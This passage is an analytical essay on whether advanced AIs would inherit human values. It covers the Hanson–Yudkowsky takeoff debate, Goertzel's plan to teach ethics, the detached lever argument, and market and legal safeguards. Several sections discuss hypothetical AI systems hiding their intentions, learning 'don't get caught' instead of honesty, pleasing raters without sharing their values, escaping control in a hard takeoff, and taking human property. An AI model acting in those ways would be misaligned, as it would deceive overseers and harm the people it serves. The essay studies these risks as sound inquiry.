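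Yudkowsky thought Hanson had set the requirement too high. He expected an AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude, which would be enough to reach advanced nanotechnology, and keep improving after that. Twenty doublings come to six orders of magnitude, so the series of insights that Hanson dismissed would cover even the top of that range. Neither of them had much evidence about whether such a series exists.

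A slower and more public takeoff would also give people time to find out what an AI had failed to inherit. Hanson suggested that developers could hold a system back as it approached human level and test its values there. Yudkowsky distrusted such tests because the AI would face different conditions once it was powerful. This seriously limits testing, though gradual growth would make each change in conditions smaller.

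But a shared takeoff preserves accumulated knowledge better than it preserves values. Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson had argued only that AIs would not race ahead of one another, which is much easier to believe than that AIs as a group would not race ahead of humans. A community of AIs could pass down our engineering for many generations, adding to it every year, without caring about the people who began it. Hanson answered that the AIs would need to preserve the institutions that kept the peace among them. This is a reason to expect restraint even from AIs that had inherited no human motives.

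### Whether content carries values

Hanson says that our accumulated content implicitly contains values, but he doesn't explain how, and it might do so in several ways. For example, an AI that studies a building code requiring fire doors could work out that people don't want to burn to death, which is knowledge of a human value. If it then designs offices according to the code, it will also act as though it cared about people, because the doors protect them whatever the designer wants. But the AI has no reason of its own to keep the rule if the law changes, or if leaving out the doors would save money and nobody would notice. A human engineer who learned the same code might still fit the doors, because she already cared about people.

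People can follow a law to the letter and still defeat its purpose. A good tax adviser may know the tax code better than the legislators who passed it, and spend his career helping clients pay less than those legislators intended. Hanson's own economics seems to assume that people can follow laws without sharing the aims behind them. He says that economists understand well how truly selfish creatures can cooperate, and that a global economy of such creatures would survive with somewhat more spending on policing. If selfish creatures can run courts and honour contracts, then AIs could take over ours and remain as selfish as before.

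Cyc, Hanson's own example of valuable content, is an even plainer case. He wrote that it was hard to see how such a system could be very dangerous, however much knowledge it contained, as long as it only drew conclusions and asked questions. He seems to have been right, because a large stock of human knowledge had not given Cyc any aims, human or otherwise.

His broad definition of content makes the difficulty worse, because it makes the first premise more plausible but the second less plausible. If content includes every habit of attention that helps a mind think well, it is easy to believe that minds are mostly content. But a habit of looking for edges in an image, or for a common cause behind two events, doesn't obviously contain any values.

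Hanson's argument is strongest if the content comes directly from a human mind. An em would have its original's affections, loyalties and sense of shame, and if engineers could move these intact into a new architecture, human motives would go with them. It is not clear that engineers could do this. A woman's love for her daughter involves many memories, which look like content, but it also involves the drives that make those memories matter to her, and these may be part of the brain's design. Hanson partly concedes this in *Wrapping Up*, where he says that modelling the architecture of AIs on that of ems would allow "more reliable value matches". If content carried values by itself, the choice of architecture would make little difference to the match.

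Another problem is that competition produced this content, and competition preserves whatever helps its bearers win. A reputation for honest dealing may remain useful to AIs that trade with one another, but tenderness towards the old and sick may not. Hanson's historical rule, that people leave an older heritage for a faster-growing one when they can, should also apply to AIs. Once AIs were producing new knowledge much faster than people ever did, they would have the same reason to abandon our heritage that our ancestors had to give up hunting. Those ancestors did not stop loving their children when they took up farming, but they still had the brains of hunters, and an AI with a new architecture would not.

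### What deep learning has done to the dispute

Since about 2012, nearly all the important progress in AI has come from deep learning, in which a large network of simple units adjusts the strengths of its connections until it fits many examples. This has been awkward for both men, in different ways. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, scored the predictions from the debate that events had since tested. It concludes with little hesitation that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since modern systems far outperform Cyc without needing its knowledge. Hanson had retreated somewhat by 2011, when he allowed that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

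The review favors Hanson on whether AI would converge on common designs, because most developers now use neural networks and very often the same kind, the transformer. It also favors him on the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly from 1996. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power developers used for training runs doubled about every six months, and the larger runs nearly always contributed to better results.

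Whether AIs share content was harder to score. The review favors Hanson, because developers routinely reuse parts of trained networks and can sometimes combine two models by averaging their connection strengths. Several commenters disagreed. One said that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, and another that averaging works only for models with the same starting point and early training. In Hanson's favor, a commenter noted that hobbyists were passing GPT-4's abilities on to smaller models by training them on text it had produced. The dispute may not matter much for inheritance, because models that learn from much the same human writing have a common source even if none borrows from another.

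The best evidence for doing without human content came from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying any human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this in his favour because the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved as a result. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and general tool, like the methods by which computers have long sorted lists better than people can. He had claimed that doing most of the work in an economy takes complicated combinations of such tools, not that researchers had already found them all.

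Go is also unusually well suited to a program that learns alone. The rules are short and exact, and a program can produce as much experience as it likes by playing itself. Yudkowsky admitted this, though he pointed out that humans had the same rules and still took centuries to learn how to play. AlphaGo Zero also still relied on people for the rules and the aim of winning, and in its case the developers had specified the aim exactly.

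The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. A simple, standard transformer with a great deal of computing power had beaten many more specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a simple general method can achieve a lot, and it counts against Hanson's remark about pure fantasy. But these models got their abilities from an enormous quantity of human writing, which also supports Hanson's belief that an AI would need big chunks of our heritage. The 2023 review lists the importance of human content among the questions that are hard to judge. One commenter would have decided it in Hanson's favour, arguing that the most useful systems, except game-playing programs, rely heavily on imitating human experts. That seems right for these systems, although people did not have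 to enter the knowledge by hand, which Lenat and Hanson had expected would be necessary.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in September 2021 that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He offered this as a case of reality being more extreme than the claims he felt sure of, not as a concession to Hanson, and he had described AlphaGo's rapid progress the same way. But deep learning's progress weakens one of his reasons for expecting the heritage to disappear. In his 2008 account, the AI could lose what people gave it while rewriting itself, whereas an AI that becomes powerful simply by training on more human data still has that content when it becomes powerful.

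He also worried about the content. In the same 2021 discussion, he suggested that an AI trained to predict human text might learn to hide its intentions earlier than it otherwise would, because so much of that text comes from people thinking about what other people think. The AI would have inherited this skill from humans and might use it for purposes no human shares.

Hanson has largely kept his position. In *How Different AGI Software*, he answers Yudkowsky's claims about Go by saying that most of the value of innovation comes from many small gains, which people mostly make through detailed practice. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that intelligence consists of having many tools, none fully general. He read the research as showing that several modest improvements to the brain gave humans language and the ability to build up culture. He said that evidence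 of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains could change his mind. At the time, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson attributes people's readiness to treat AIs as outsiders partly to prejudice, saying that some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind. Some probably do, but Yudkowsky's worry in 2008 was about what a new mind would want, and he would have had the same worry about a biological mind designed from scratch.

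## Inheritance through teaching: Goertzel's view and the reply about inborn machinery

Hanson expected AIs to acquire human values as a by-product of developers reusing what people already know. Ben Goertzel wants people to pass on their values deliberately, by raising an AI among humans and teaching it right and wrong much as parents teach a child. He helped start OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities roughly as broad as a human's. In an essay from about 2002, Goertzel already proposed giving an AI its values through a mixture of explicit programming and "experiential teaching". Critics of the idea have tended to discuss only the teaching.

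### The premises behind the "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, helped fund Goertzel's OpenCog project in 2008, and he was still one of the institute's advisors in 2010. That year, people who shared the institute's outlook filled the comments under one of his blog posts with hopes that OpenCog would fail before it killed everybody. Goertzel (2010) replied to the belief behind these comments in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea, as he calls it, is that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

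He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put one together from what he had read and heard, without claiming to quote anybody. It has four premises:

1. A mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough, and those values are likely to turn quickly into something with little or no respect for ours.
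3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it improves itself over and over and becomes massively more intelligent, is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agrees that the Scary Idea makes sense if you accept all four points. He objects least to the first, which he finds "reasonably plausible", though he is not convinced. He thinks great intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with the universe, which might discourage a mind from crushing other minds, but he says he is no more certain of this than of its opposite.

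Goertzel disagrees much more with the other premises. He doubts that human value is particularly fragile, because it has changed over time, already takes several forms and will probably keep changing alongside AGI. (This evidence is weaker than it looks, since all of those forms belong to creatures with human brains.) He thinks a hard takeoff is possible but can't estimate the odds. He considers one very unlikely before some AGI has obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expects progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. On the fourth premise, he has no strong sense of how a hard takeoff would turn out if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He suspects the outcome depends on many features of the AGI, which researchers will discover by experimenting with early systems.

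Goertzel mostly does not dispute the claim that friendly minds are rare. He explained why in 2012, when he recalled a class he had taught at Rutgers University two years earlier. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute told the students in a guest lecture that a superhuman AGI built without a careful theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. By his account, when he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random from mind space would have effectively no chance of being friendly. He replied that this was irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, make it act on its goals more consistently than people do, and then raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. Salamon, he says, fell back on the point that some risk remained and that it was better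 to be safe than sorry.

We have only Goertzel's side of this conversation. His reply is good against the argument as he reports it, because the builders would choose the goals, the architecture and the upbringing. But the question then becomes whether those choices would work. A goal system that looks friendly might not be, and a caring upbringing might do nothing for a mind that can't respond to it.

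Hanson also commented on the 2010 post in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He agreed with Goertzel that people should not try to stop AGI, but he was much less hopeful about its values. He still doubted that a local takeoff would happen, and thought that if one did, the AI's creators would have only a remote chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design. However, he thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures with different values from ours and behaviour we would dislike. In that sense, he wrote, he regarded a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely. He considered this "ok (if not ideal)", since our own values have moved away from our ancestors', and thought attempting a world government to prevent it would be riskier.

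If Hanson is right, a good upbringing gives AIs only their first values, and competition then removes any that don't give them an advantage. Goertzel could answer that he also expects values to evolve and doesn't mind. But then "robust" means only that there will always be some values that their holders approve of, which isn't enough for people who want AIs to keep caring about humans.

### What Goertzel would teach, and how

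Goertzel has a reason for teaching human values to an AGI that does not depend on any view about takeoff. He describes human value as "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and he thinks people understand it mostly through habit, empathy and remembered episodes, and less through explicit statements. Someone may know how to comfort a grieving friend without knowing what rule they are following. If nobody can write these values down, programmers can't code them and mathematicians can't prove that an AI will respect them. Goertzel concludes that the best way to pass on human values is probably to interact with the AGI in real life, though he admits that this process doesn't readily lend itself to guarantees.

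Goertzel would start with simple systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters, scientists' helpers and robot maids. Researchers would study these systems' thinking and ethical behaviour, and would try to develop a theory of both. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over us and prevent disasters. In 2010 he was more worried that nasty people would misuse the early systems than that the systems would get out of control by themselves. He recognises that anyone who accepts the Scary Idea would find even an artificial toddler too dangerous, because it might undergo a hard takeoff. His teaching plan therefore relies heavily on rejecting the third premise. Goertzel (2015) still expected experiments with early OpenCog systems to largely settle what top-level goals an advanced one should have.

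A fuller version of the proposal appeared about sixteen months after the post. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, don't claim that any method can guarantee a friendly AGI, and they aim only to improve the odds. Their first recommendation is to engineer the ability to acquire ethical knowledge, and teaching comes second. They link six kinds of memory to six ethical abilities, and propose to reach each one with a different kind of communication:

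| Kind of memory | Ethical ability | Way of teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (particular events) | Judging a situation by similar ones in the past | Acting out or evoking scenes |
| Sensorimotor | Feeling something of what another person feels | Making pictures or sounds that evoke an experience |
| Declarative (facts and statements) | Reasoning about right and wrong | Explaining in words |
| Procedural (skills) | Doing right out of habit | Demonstrating actions for the AI to copy |
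| Attentional | Noticing when something has an ethical side | Pointing things out |
| Intentional | Managing one's own goals, including when ends justify means | Telling the AI what one is trying to do |

The lessons should suit the pupil's stage of development. An AGI that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers will get little from a lecture on the abstract nature of justice, because it has no experience to relate it to. Teachers should reward or reproach the AI for its choices and explain why. They should also be seen to follow their own principles. If the AI catches a teacher being inconsistent, though, it can ask about it and may learn that human ethics is subtler than it had supposed. Goertzel and Pitt planned to begin in a shared game world, where human players would act as teachers and the AI could also watch how they treated one another. Later, many people could teach it at once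 over the internet. It might give more weight to teachers whom others seemed to accept, judging by how often people chose to deal with them again.

Goertzel and Pitt would not rely on teaching alone. They would bias OpenCog's goal system from the start towards seeking the teacher's approval, and they want AGIs to have a strong built-in motivation to consult others before modifying themselves. Their game characters had a demand for "affiliation", which made them seek company and attention, although Goertzel and Pitt say they did not choose such demands to promote friendliness. Wanting the teacher's approval gives a system a reason to learn what it is taught, but also a reason to please the teacher without adopting the teacher's values.

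They concede that human empathy has roots an AI would lack, including infants' physical contact with their parents and people's ability to synchronise their breathing with those nearby. An AI with a plastic body, or with no body except a character in a game, would be very different from any human who has ever lived, even if its mind had a human design. They recommend moving away from the human system of motives rather than trying to recreate these conditions, partly because people with great power and no oversight often abuse it. They would give the AGI a few explicit and fairly stable top goals from which it would work out the rest. Its teachers would then mostly help it understand and apply goals that engineers had already chosen.

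Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of the Singularity Institute, questioned Goertzel about his optimism in a written exchange during the first half of 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Goertzel thought it might be true in principle that any level of intelligence could go with any goal, but he questioned whether that mattered. His "Interdependency Thesis" holds that in practice a mind's level of intelligence affects which goals it is likely to have. He thought that if somebody built a superintelligence to calculate the digits of pi and connected it to the real world, its goal would very probably give way to a less idiotic one.

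Muehlhauser could not see why an intelligent system would decide that its own final goal was stupid, especially since it would have a reason to protect it. A commenter added that plenty of intelligent people have happily devoted their lives to pi. Goertzel is right that what matters is which minds are likely, and the descent objection depends on the same point. But he never explains why intelligence would favour goals that are good for us. An AI could give up on pi for a more interesting use of our planet that was also bad for us.

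At the end of the dialogue, Goertzel said he had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would "turn out benevolent" with a proper upbringing, but he acknowledged that he could rationally argue only that this was plausible. He thought the institute likewise had strong intuitions about danger but arguments that supported only weak conclusions. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, was more cautious about the same method in another of Muehlhauser's interviews, Muehlhauser and Wang (2012). Wang expected people to make AGIs safe mainly by controlling their experience, which he compared to education, but he said that even this could not guarantee safety.

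### The detached lever

In July 2008, more than two years before Goertzel's post, Yudkowsky answered proposals to raise an AI to be kind. He called their mistake the detached lever fallacy, after the plot of an old television show that someone had described to him. The heroes have to steer through crowded asteroid belts, but the evil aliens can dematerialise their ships and fly straight through. When the heroes capture an alien ship, the captain pries a lever off its bridge and takes it home, and after that his own ship can dematerialise too.

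Of course, the lever should have been useless without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks that people who would give an AI loving parents and expect it to grow up loving are doing what the captain did. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Upbringing affects children as it does because evolution has built machinery into them that responds to it.
2. The machinery is hidden and nearly the same in everyone, whereas upbringings are visible and vary, so people give upbringing the credit for the whole result.
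3. An AI will not have this machinery unless somebody puts it there.
4. So a kind upbringing is not by itself a reason to expect a kind AI.

He supports the first step with the example of an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. It needs all the fur-growing machinery of an animal whose fur is always thick, plus a way to sense the cold and a connection between the two. Responding to the environment therefore takes more inborn complexity than growing the same fur in all weather. A lizard has none of this machinery, so cold weather will not make it grow fur.

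Yudkowsky thinks culture works the same way, and gives the example that a fish can't be raised as a Mormon. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of words from several languages, with no consistent grammar, turn it into a creole, a true language with its own grammar, so they do more than copy what is around them. People also tend to return kindness, which Yudkowsky attributes to natural selection among creatures that dealt with one another repeatedly and did better by cooperating with those who cooperated. Parents who are kind to a child can rely on this response without knowing that it exists.

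The second step explains why sensible people make the mistake. We notice the word "apple" because we hear it only sometimes, but the part of the brain that recognises apples is always there, and most people have never heard of it. Similarly, people have seen strict and lenient families but never a human family raising a child with a non-human brain, so they easily forget how much the brain contributes.

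An AI designed only to make as many paperclips as possible would still want paperclips after a happy childhood, because nothing in it would turn affection into concern for others. The argument also counts against the common fear that an AI will come to hate those above it, as people who feel slighted may. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect this unless its programmers have somehow given it that response. He is also fairly confident, though, that silicon could support the machinery for human responses, since carbon can.

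Hanson accepted in the comments that treating an AI program like a human child would not be enough. He asked whether Yudkowsky would at least agree that a "grown" AI would depend on the environment in which people had raised it. Yudkowsky agreed, provided they rephrased this to say that the grown AI will depend on how its programmers made the young AI depend on its environment. This wording seems right, and it is compatible with both views, because teaching can make a large difference to an AI while the same teaching can have very different effects on different designs.

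Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued about the history of AI. Yudkowsky had compared the error to that of programmers who wrote "apple" in a database and thought the machine then knew about apples. He had a similar complaint about Cyc. Hanson had been one of those programmers and thought the comparison slandered a generation. He said that giving data structures suggestive names was reasonable, and that any confusion it caused had slowed progress by no more than a factor of two. Yudkowsky did not dispute the figure but thought that treating programs as people had caused the field's most exaggerated claims. Goertzel does not make the error in this crude form, since he and Pitt put the ability to learn ethics ahead of the lessons.

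### Is it easier to build kindness in?

Yudkowsky also claims that it would be easier to program an AI to be nice unconditionally than to program it to become nice if it has kind but strict parents, and that anyone who can't do the first certainly can't do the second. If that were true, teaching an AI to be nice would be pointless, because anyone who knew how to make the teaching work could program the AI to be nice without it.

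But this does not follow from the example of the fur. Thick fur is the same whether or not the cold brings it on, so the conditional version must be more complicated. With most of what children learn, though, the environment supplies content that was never in the genes. A baby who can learn any human language needs far less built in than a baby born knowing all of them. One commenter similarly argued that a mind that can multiply any two numbers is probably simpler to specify than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. If human values are as complicated as Yudkowsky believes, building something that learns them may well be easier than writing them all in.

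His own estimate of how much is inborn, given in a 2022 online chat with the writer Scott Alexander, supports this. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes 750 megabytes in total. If 90 per cent of that is junk and a tenth of the rest concerns wiring the brain, the wiring instructions come to 7.5 megabytes. The percentages are guesses, and Kurzweil's figures imply something several times larger, but either total is tiny compared with what an adult brain holds, so most of what it holds must come from learning.

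Yudkowsky's own plan for a Friendly AI is also conditional, since the AI would get its values by working out what people would want on reflection. So he can't object to an AI learning its values from people, but he argues that someone has to design how it learns them, and that this is most of the problem. He writes that the word "learning" makes it sound as if the magic were in the environment and people only had to get it into the machine. Goertzel and Pitt accept this point in their first recommendation, which names the abilities an ethical AGI should have, but naming an ability such as empathy is much easier than building it.

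### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught"

Alexander asked Yudkowsky about a child whose parents punish him for stealing a cookie. The child might learn not to steal, or he might learn not to get caught. Most children seem to learn at least some of the first lesson, and a few people would stay honest even if they had absolute power. Alexander asked why an AI should learn only not to get caught.

Yudkowsky answered that human children are born with something like a prepared list of parts from which a decent upbringing can usually build a conscience. Empathy was his example of how such a part might have evolved. Our ancestors could already predict other people by running their own brains in a kind of pretend mode. Creatures that gain by doing each other favours need to know what others like, and a simple way to find out is to imagine being them and notice how it feels. A small addition to this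 ability could make people feel some of what they imagine others feeling, which is why we wince when somebody drops a rock on his foot. He saw no reason why training an AI would produce the same mechanism. He also thought several things would go wrong at once, so getting one or even three of them to go as they do in children would not save us.

Alexander suggested that ordinary learning might be enough to produce a conscience. A five-year-old is bad at stealing, so he gets caught even when he thinks he won't be. After trying both, he learns that "never steal" works better than "steal when you won't get caught", and he may never test the second rule again once he is clever enough to follow it successfully. If this is how conscience forms, an AI might acquire one the same way, provided its teachers start while it is still easy to catch. That would favour Goertzel's artificial toddlers. However,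 an AI that goes on learning as its abilities grow could unlearn the habit as soon as it could get away with stealing.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea, citing experimental psychology as a whole and the Soviet Union's failure to raise selfless "New Soviet" people. The only specific experiment he cited was the Wason selection task. In a typical version, subjects see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule, such as that every card with an even number on one side is red on the other. Most do badly. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. He said the usual explanation is that people have a built-in ability to detect cheats.

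Neither piece of evidence seems decisive. The Soviet Union was not a controlled experiment, and one reader doubted that many people had made a serious and competent attempt to raise New Soviet children. Another reader thought that people might do better on the drinking question simply because it is familiar. He gave the card task to text-davinci-003, a language model from OpenAI, and it failed ten times out of ten. When he changed the question to whether anyone had a hand on a hot stove, it got nine out of ten right. This was only a quick test, but the stove question doesn't involve cheating and the model didn't evolve in tribes, so a pattern of success and failure like the human one doesn't have to come from an inborn cheat detector. The test doesn't show that people lack inborn social instincts, and a commenter with some twenty years in or near experimental psychology thought Yudkowsky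 was absolutely right that people have them.

Finally, Alexander suggested that engineers could copy the parts of the brain's design that make children take punishment as a moral lesson. He asked whether an artificial network with the same structure as a brain and the same experiences would turn out the same, and expected the answer to be yes almost by definition. Yudkowsky said no, because evolution and childhood are two separate learning processes in humans, and nothing developers can do with today's training methods will produce "an evolved human with 7.5MB of brain-wiring information and a childhood". Alexander decided that he had confused the two processes and dropped the point.

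Several readers thought he had given up too soon, and they seem to have been right. He was asking whether programmers could write the equivalent of those 7.5 megabytes themselves and then let the system have its childhood, rather than asking for training to rediscover what evolution had found. Yudkowsky had given a better answer a little earlier, when he said that nobody can explain how genes build empathy out of wiring instructions. That is a practical obstacle, which research could remove. But Yudkowsky did not consider the question very important at this point, because he did not expect anyone to build AGI that way.

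Programmers do have one advantage over parents. Parents can withhold dessert, but the child's own brain determines what feels rewarding, and a defiant child may enjoy defiance hundreds of times a day. Programmers can write an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour during training, however they like. But as long as they can't reliably read the AI's thoughts, they can only score the behaviour they see, so they may not be able to tell whether it has learned not to steal or just not to get caught.

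Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, repeated the argument in 2025 in the online material for their book on AI risk. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* argues that cruelty and kindness are both oddly human, since the human brain is in some sense predisposed towards each, and that an AI in a kindergarten would not necessarily turn out either kind or recognisably cruel. Developers were by then already training AIs to imitate people, so Yudkowsky and Soares added that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. The example is a fair warning against inferring human motives from human behaviour, but it is slightly unfair because drunkenness depends on alcohol in the blood, whereas an AI that imitated a mathematician very well would have to be able to do some mathematics. It is hard to say whether kindness is more like drunkenness or mathematics, and the example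 doesn't settle the question.

### A chimpanzee in the family

Researchers have tried at least once to give a non-human a human upbringing under fairly careful observation. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a female chimpanzee about seven months old, and raised her for nine months with their son Donald, who was a few months older. They dressed, fed, cuddled and corrected the two in much the same way and tested them regularly. Kellogg wanted to know how far a human environment could make an ape behave like a human.

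It had a considerable effect. Gua learned to drink from a glass and eat with a spoon, and for some time she obeyed spoken instructions better than Donald did. She also became very attached to Winthrop. But she never learned to say a word, though the Kelloggs tried to teach her, and by the end Donald understood instructions better than she did. He had also begun to copy the barks she made for food.

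The case supports the main claim behind the detached lever argument. The same parents raised the ape and the human child in the same house, but only the boy was becoming a normal human child, so the difference must have come largely from what each brought to the upbringing. Even the imitation went mainly in one direction, since the boy picked up the ape's noises but the ape did not pick up his speech.

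It also shows that the inborn machinery comes in degrees. Chimpanzees share much with us, including long childhoods and strong attachments to their caregivers, and Gua could respond to much of what the Kelloggs did. Her difficulty with speech may have been partly a difficulty in controlling her voice. Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising in 1966, learned more than a hundred signs from American Sign Language, though researchers still argue about how closely her signing resembled language. A teacher who adapts to the pupil can evidently get further than one who treats it as a human child. Goertzel and Pitt have this in mind when they match their teaching methods to OpenCog's kinds of memory.

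Gua is an imperfect guide to AI, though. Evolution had given her a capacity for affection before the Kelloggs met her, and what she lacked was mostly the ability to talk. A language model can discuss affection fluently, but it is an open question whether it has anything like the attachment Gua had. The Kelloggs also studied only one young animal, for less than a year, so we can't tell from her case whether a good upbringing would hold in an adult much more powerful than its parents.

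The detached lever argument establishes that inheritance through teaching needs a suitable learner, which won't appear by itself. This defeats the plan of taking any AI and raising it lovingly, but not Goertzel's plan to build a suitable learner first, though he has not shown that he can. Evolution produced such a learner without foresight, so one is certainly possible, but the process took a very long time and the first attempt did not have to succeed. Goertzel would also allow himself many attempts, using systems weak enough for people to correct, which is reasonable if AGI will arrive gradually, as he believes. If it does not, people might not get another attempt after the first system with a serious fault in its conscience.

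## Inheritance through markets and law: Hanson's later view

Goertzel's plan needs engineers to build a pupil that can learn to be kind. In his writing since the 2008 debate, Hanson has relied more on customers, courts and a tolerant attitude to the future. His earlier argument was that AIs would take over our heritage as accumulated content. He has since made three further claims, which are easy to run together:

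1. Buyers want AIs that fit into human roles, so makers will give AIs human-like habits.
2. Shared law and property can keep the peace among agents that want different things.
3. Human values change greatly anyway, so we should treat AIs that carry our culture as descendants and let them differ from us.

The claim about buyers is a prediction about what AIs will be like, while the claim about descendants is a judgement about what we should accept. That judgement could be right even if AIs turn out nothing like us, and someone could agree that most AIs will resemble us and still want to prevent the ones that don't.

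### What customers would choose

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased several conversations in which Hanson defended these ideas. In one, with the AI researcher Katja Grace, Hanson says that the best way to make AIs succeed as products is to make them act as though they have our values. He thinks people acquire values in much the same way, because we pressure children to act as if they shared our values and in time they do share them, and he asks why AIs would be different.

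The first half of this is plausible. A clinic that buys an AI receptionist will want it to be patient and discreet, and a company that can supply one will outsell a company that can't. This demand helps determine which AIs get made, so it makes minds that behave well around people more likely to be built, however rare they are among possible minds.

The inference from how AIs act to what they want is much weaker. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this part of Hanson's story under-argued in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the idea that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values relevantly like ours. As in Kurzweil's free market, buyers can reward only the behaviour they see, and an AI receptionist that cared only about its ratings might treat callers just as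 well as one that cared about the callers. Hanson's comparison with children doesn't solve this problem, because children may have an inborn mechanism that turns social pressure into a conscience.

One of Hanson's own examples even suggests the opposite. He tells Grace that people put on a persona at work and hold back their feelings because their colleagues prefer it, which has made us a kind of zombie worker. But most people still have those feelings when they go home, so the pressure has changed what they do in the office much more than what they want.

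Hanson and Grace came close to this problem when they discussed whether AIs would be conscious. Hanson guessed that customers would pay at least five per cent more for a conscious cook or chauffeur, and suggested that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious might be to make it so. Grace thought buyers might prefer the unconscious version. The same question applies to values. The market will tend to produce real concern for people if that is the cheapest way to get considerate behaviour, and a good imitation if that is cheaper. In Lantz's account, Hanson gives no evidence about which is cheaper.

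Hanson also replies that we barely know our own motives. We can't say whether we want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits, so it is hard to complain that an AI does the right things for the wrong reasons. This is a fair warning against demanding pure motives from a machine. But a man who can't tell whether he values his friends for themselves or for their business may find out when one of them goes bankrupt. The worry about AIs is similar: motives that have led to the same behaviour for years could lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

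Some AIs might also sell well without having human values at all. One of Hanson's critics imagines an AI housekeeper that wants only to clean houses. It would be an excellent product, and perhaps a contented one, but if every later mind inherited its values, the future might be full of clean, empty houses. And if AIs eventually do most of the buying, an AI that sells to other AIs will have little commercial reason to get on with people.

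Hanson dismisses the usual example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips as a cartoonish extreme, because he can't imagine an environment in which evolution would favour it. He is probably right that an AI would do badly if it spent all its resources on paperclips while its rivals invested theirs. But a patient AI could compete as hard as its rivals and make the paperclips later. Carlsmith notes that Hanson tends not to say how alien is too alien, and wonders whether a diverse ecosystem of different office supplies would be much better.

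### Law in place of shared values

If the market can't guarantee human motives, law might make them unnecessary. Hanson argued this in *Prefer Law to Values* in October 2009, after a workshop where about two dozen people mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Rather than study a survey of each country's values, most would look for a place where they could live near people they knew and liked, earn a good living, and have little fear of being robbed or killed.

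Hanson thinks we should choose robots in the same way. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, we should want them to be productive and law-abiding, as we should want immigrants to be. Once they are vastly more capable, we will be more like retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to sell and mostly need the locals to respect their property. In such a rich universe, Hanson expects that even a modest "retirement income" would buy humans a comfortable life.

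Unlike the other answers to the mind-space argument, Hanson's later view doesn't need AIs to have human motives. On this view, AIs would inherit our institutions and maintain them for their own reasons, so even a robot that valued paperclips would have to buy the metal to make them.

Hanson allows that other people's values matter a little. For example, someone who loves quiet hiking trails has a reason to dislike newcomers who love hiking. He thinks peace and productivity usually matter much more, which may be true of human neighbours. But AIs could compete with us for land, sunlight and minerals, which we need and almost any AI could use. A huge population of AIs could outbid us for these resources without breaking any law, so humans would need enough property to live on as well as secure title to it.

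One commenter on the post asked why, if engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they should not give them other good values too. Hanson relies mainly on incentives rather than built-in obedience, so this question is not a problem for him, but he does have to explain why much stronger AIs would have an interest in continuing to protect human property.

### Would AIs have a reason to protect our property?

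The author of *Might law save us from uncaring AI* at first doubted that law could protect us from AIs far more powerful than we are, and later came some way towards Hanson's view. The doubt rests on a simple calculation. It looks as though an AI that could take a human's property would do so if

V − C > H,

where V is the value of the property to the AI, C is the cost of stealing it and H is the value of anything the human might produce with it. As AIs become more capable, they can put the property to better use and steal it more cheaply, while people have less to offer in return.

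The calculation leaves out what the theft does to everyone else's property. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that agents need to coordinate on stable property rights, and that each of them fears being next if expropriation becomes normal. If L is the thief's expected loss from living in a world where such theft is normal, theft pays only if

V − C > H + L.

Assadi thinks L would be large if AIs owned property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he argues that these AIs would come to rely on the property system and so would not undermine it by robbing or killing humans.

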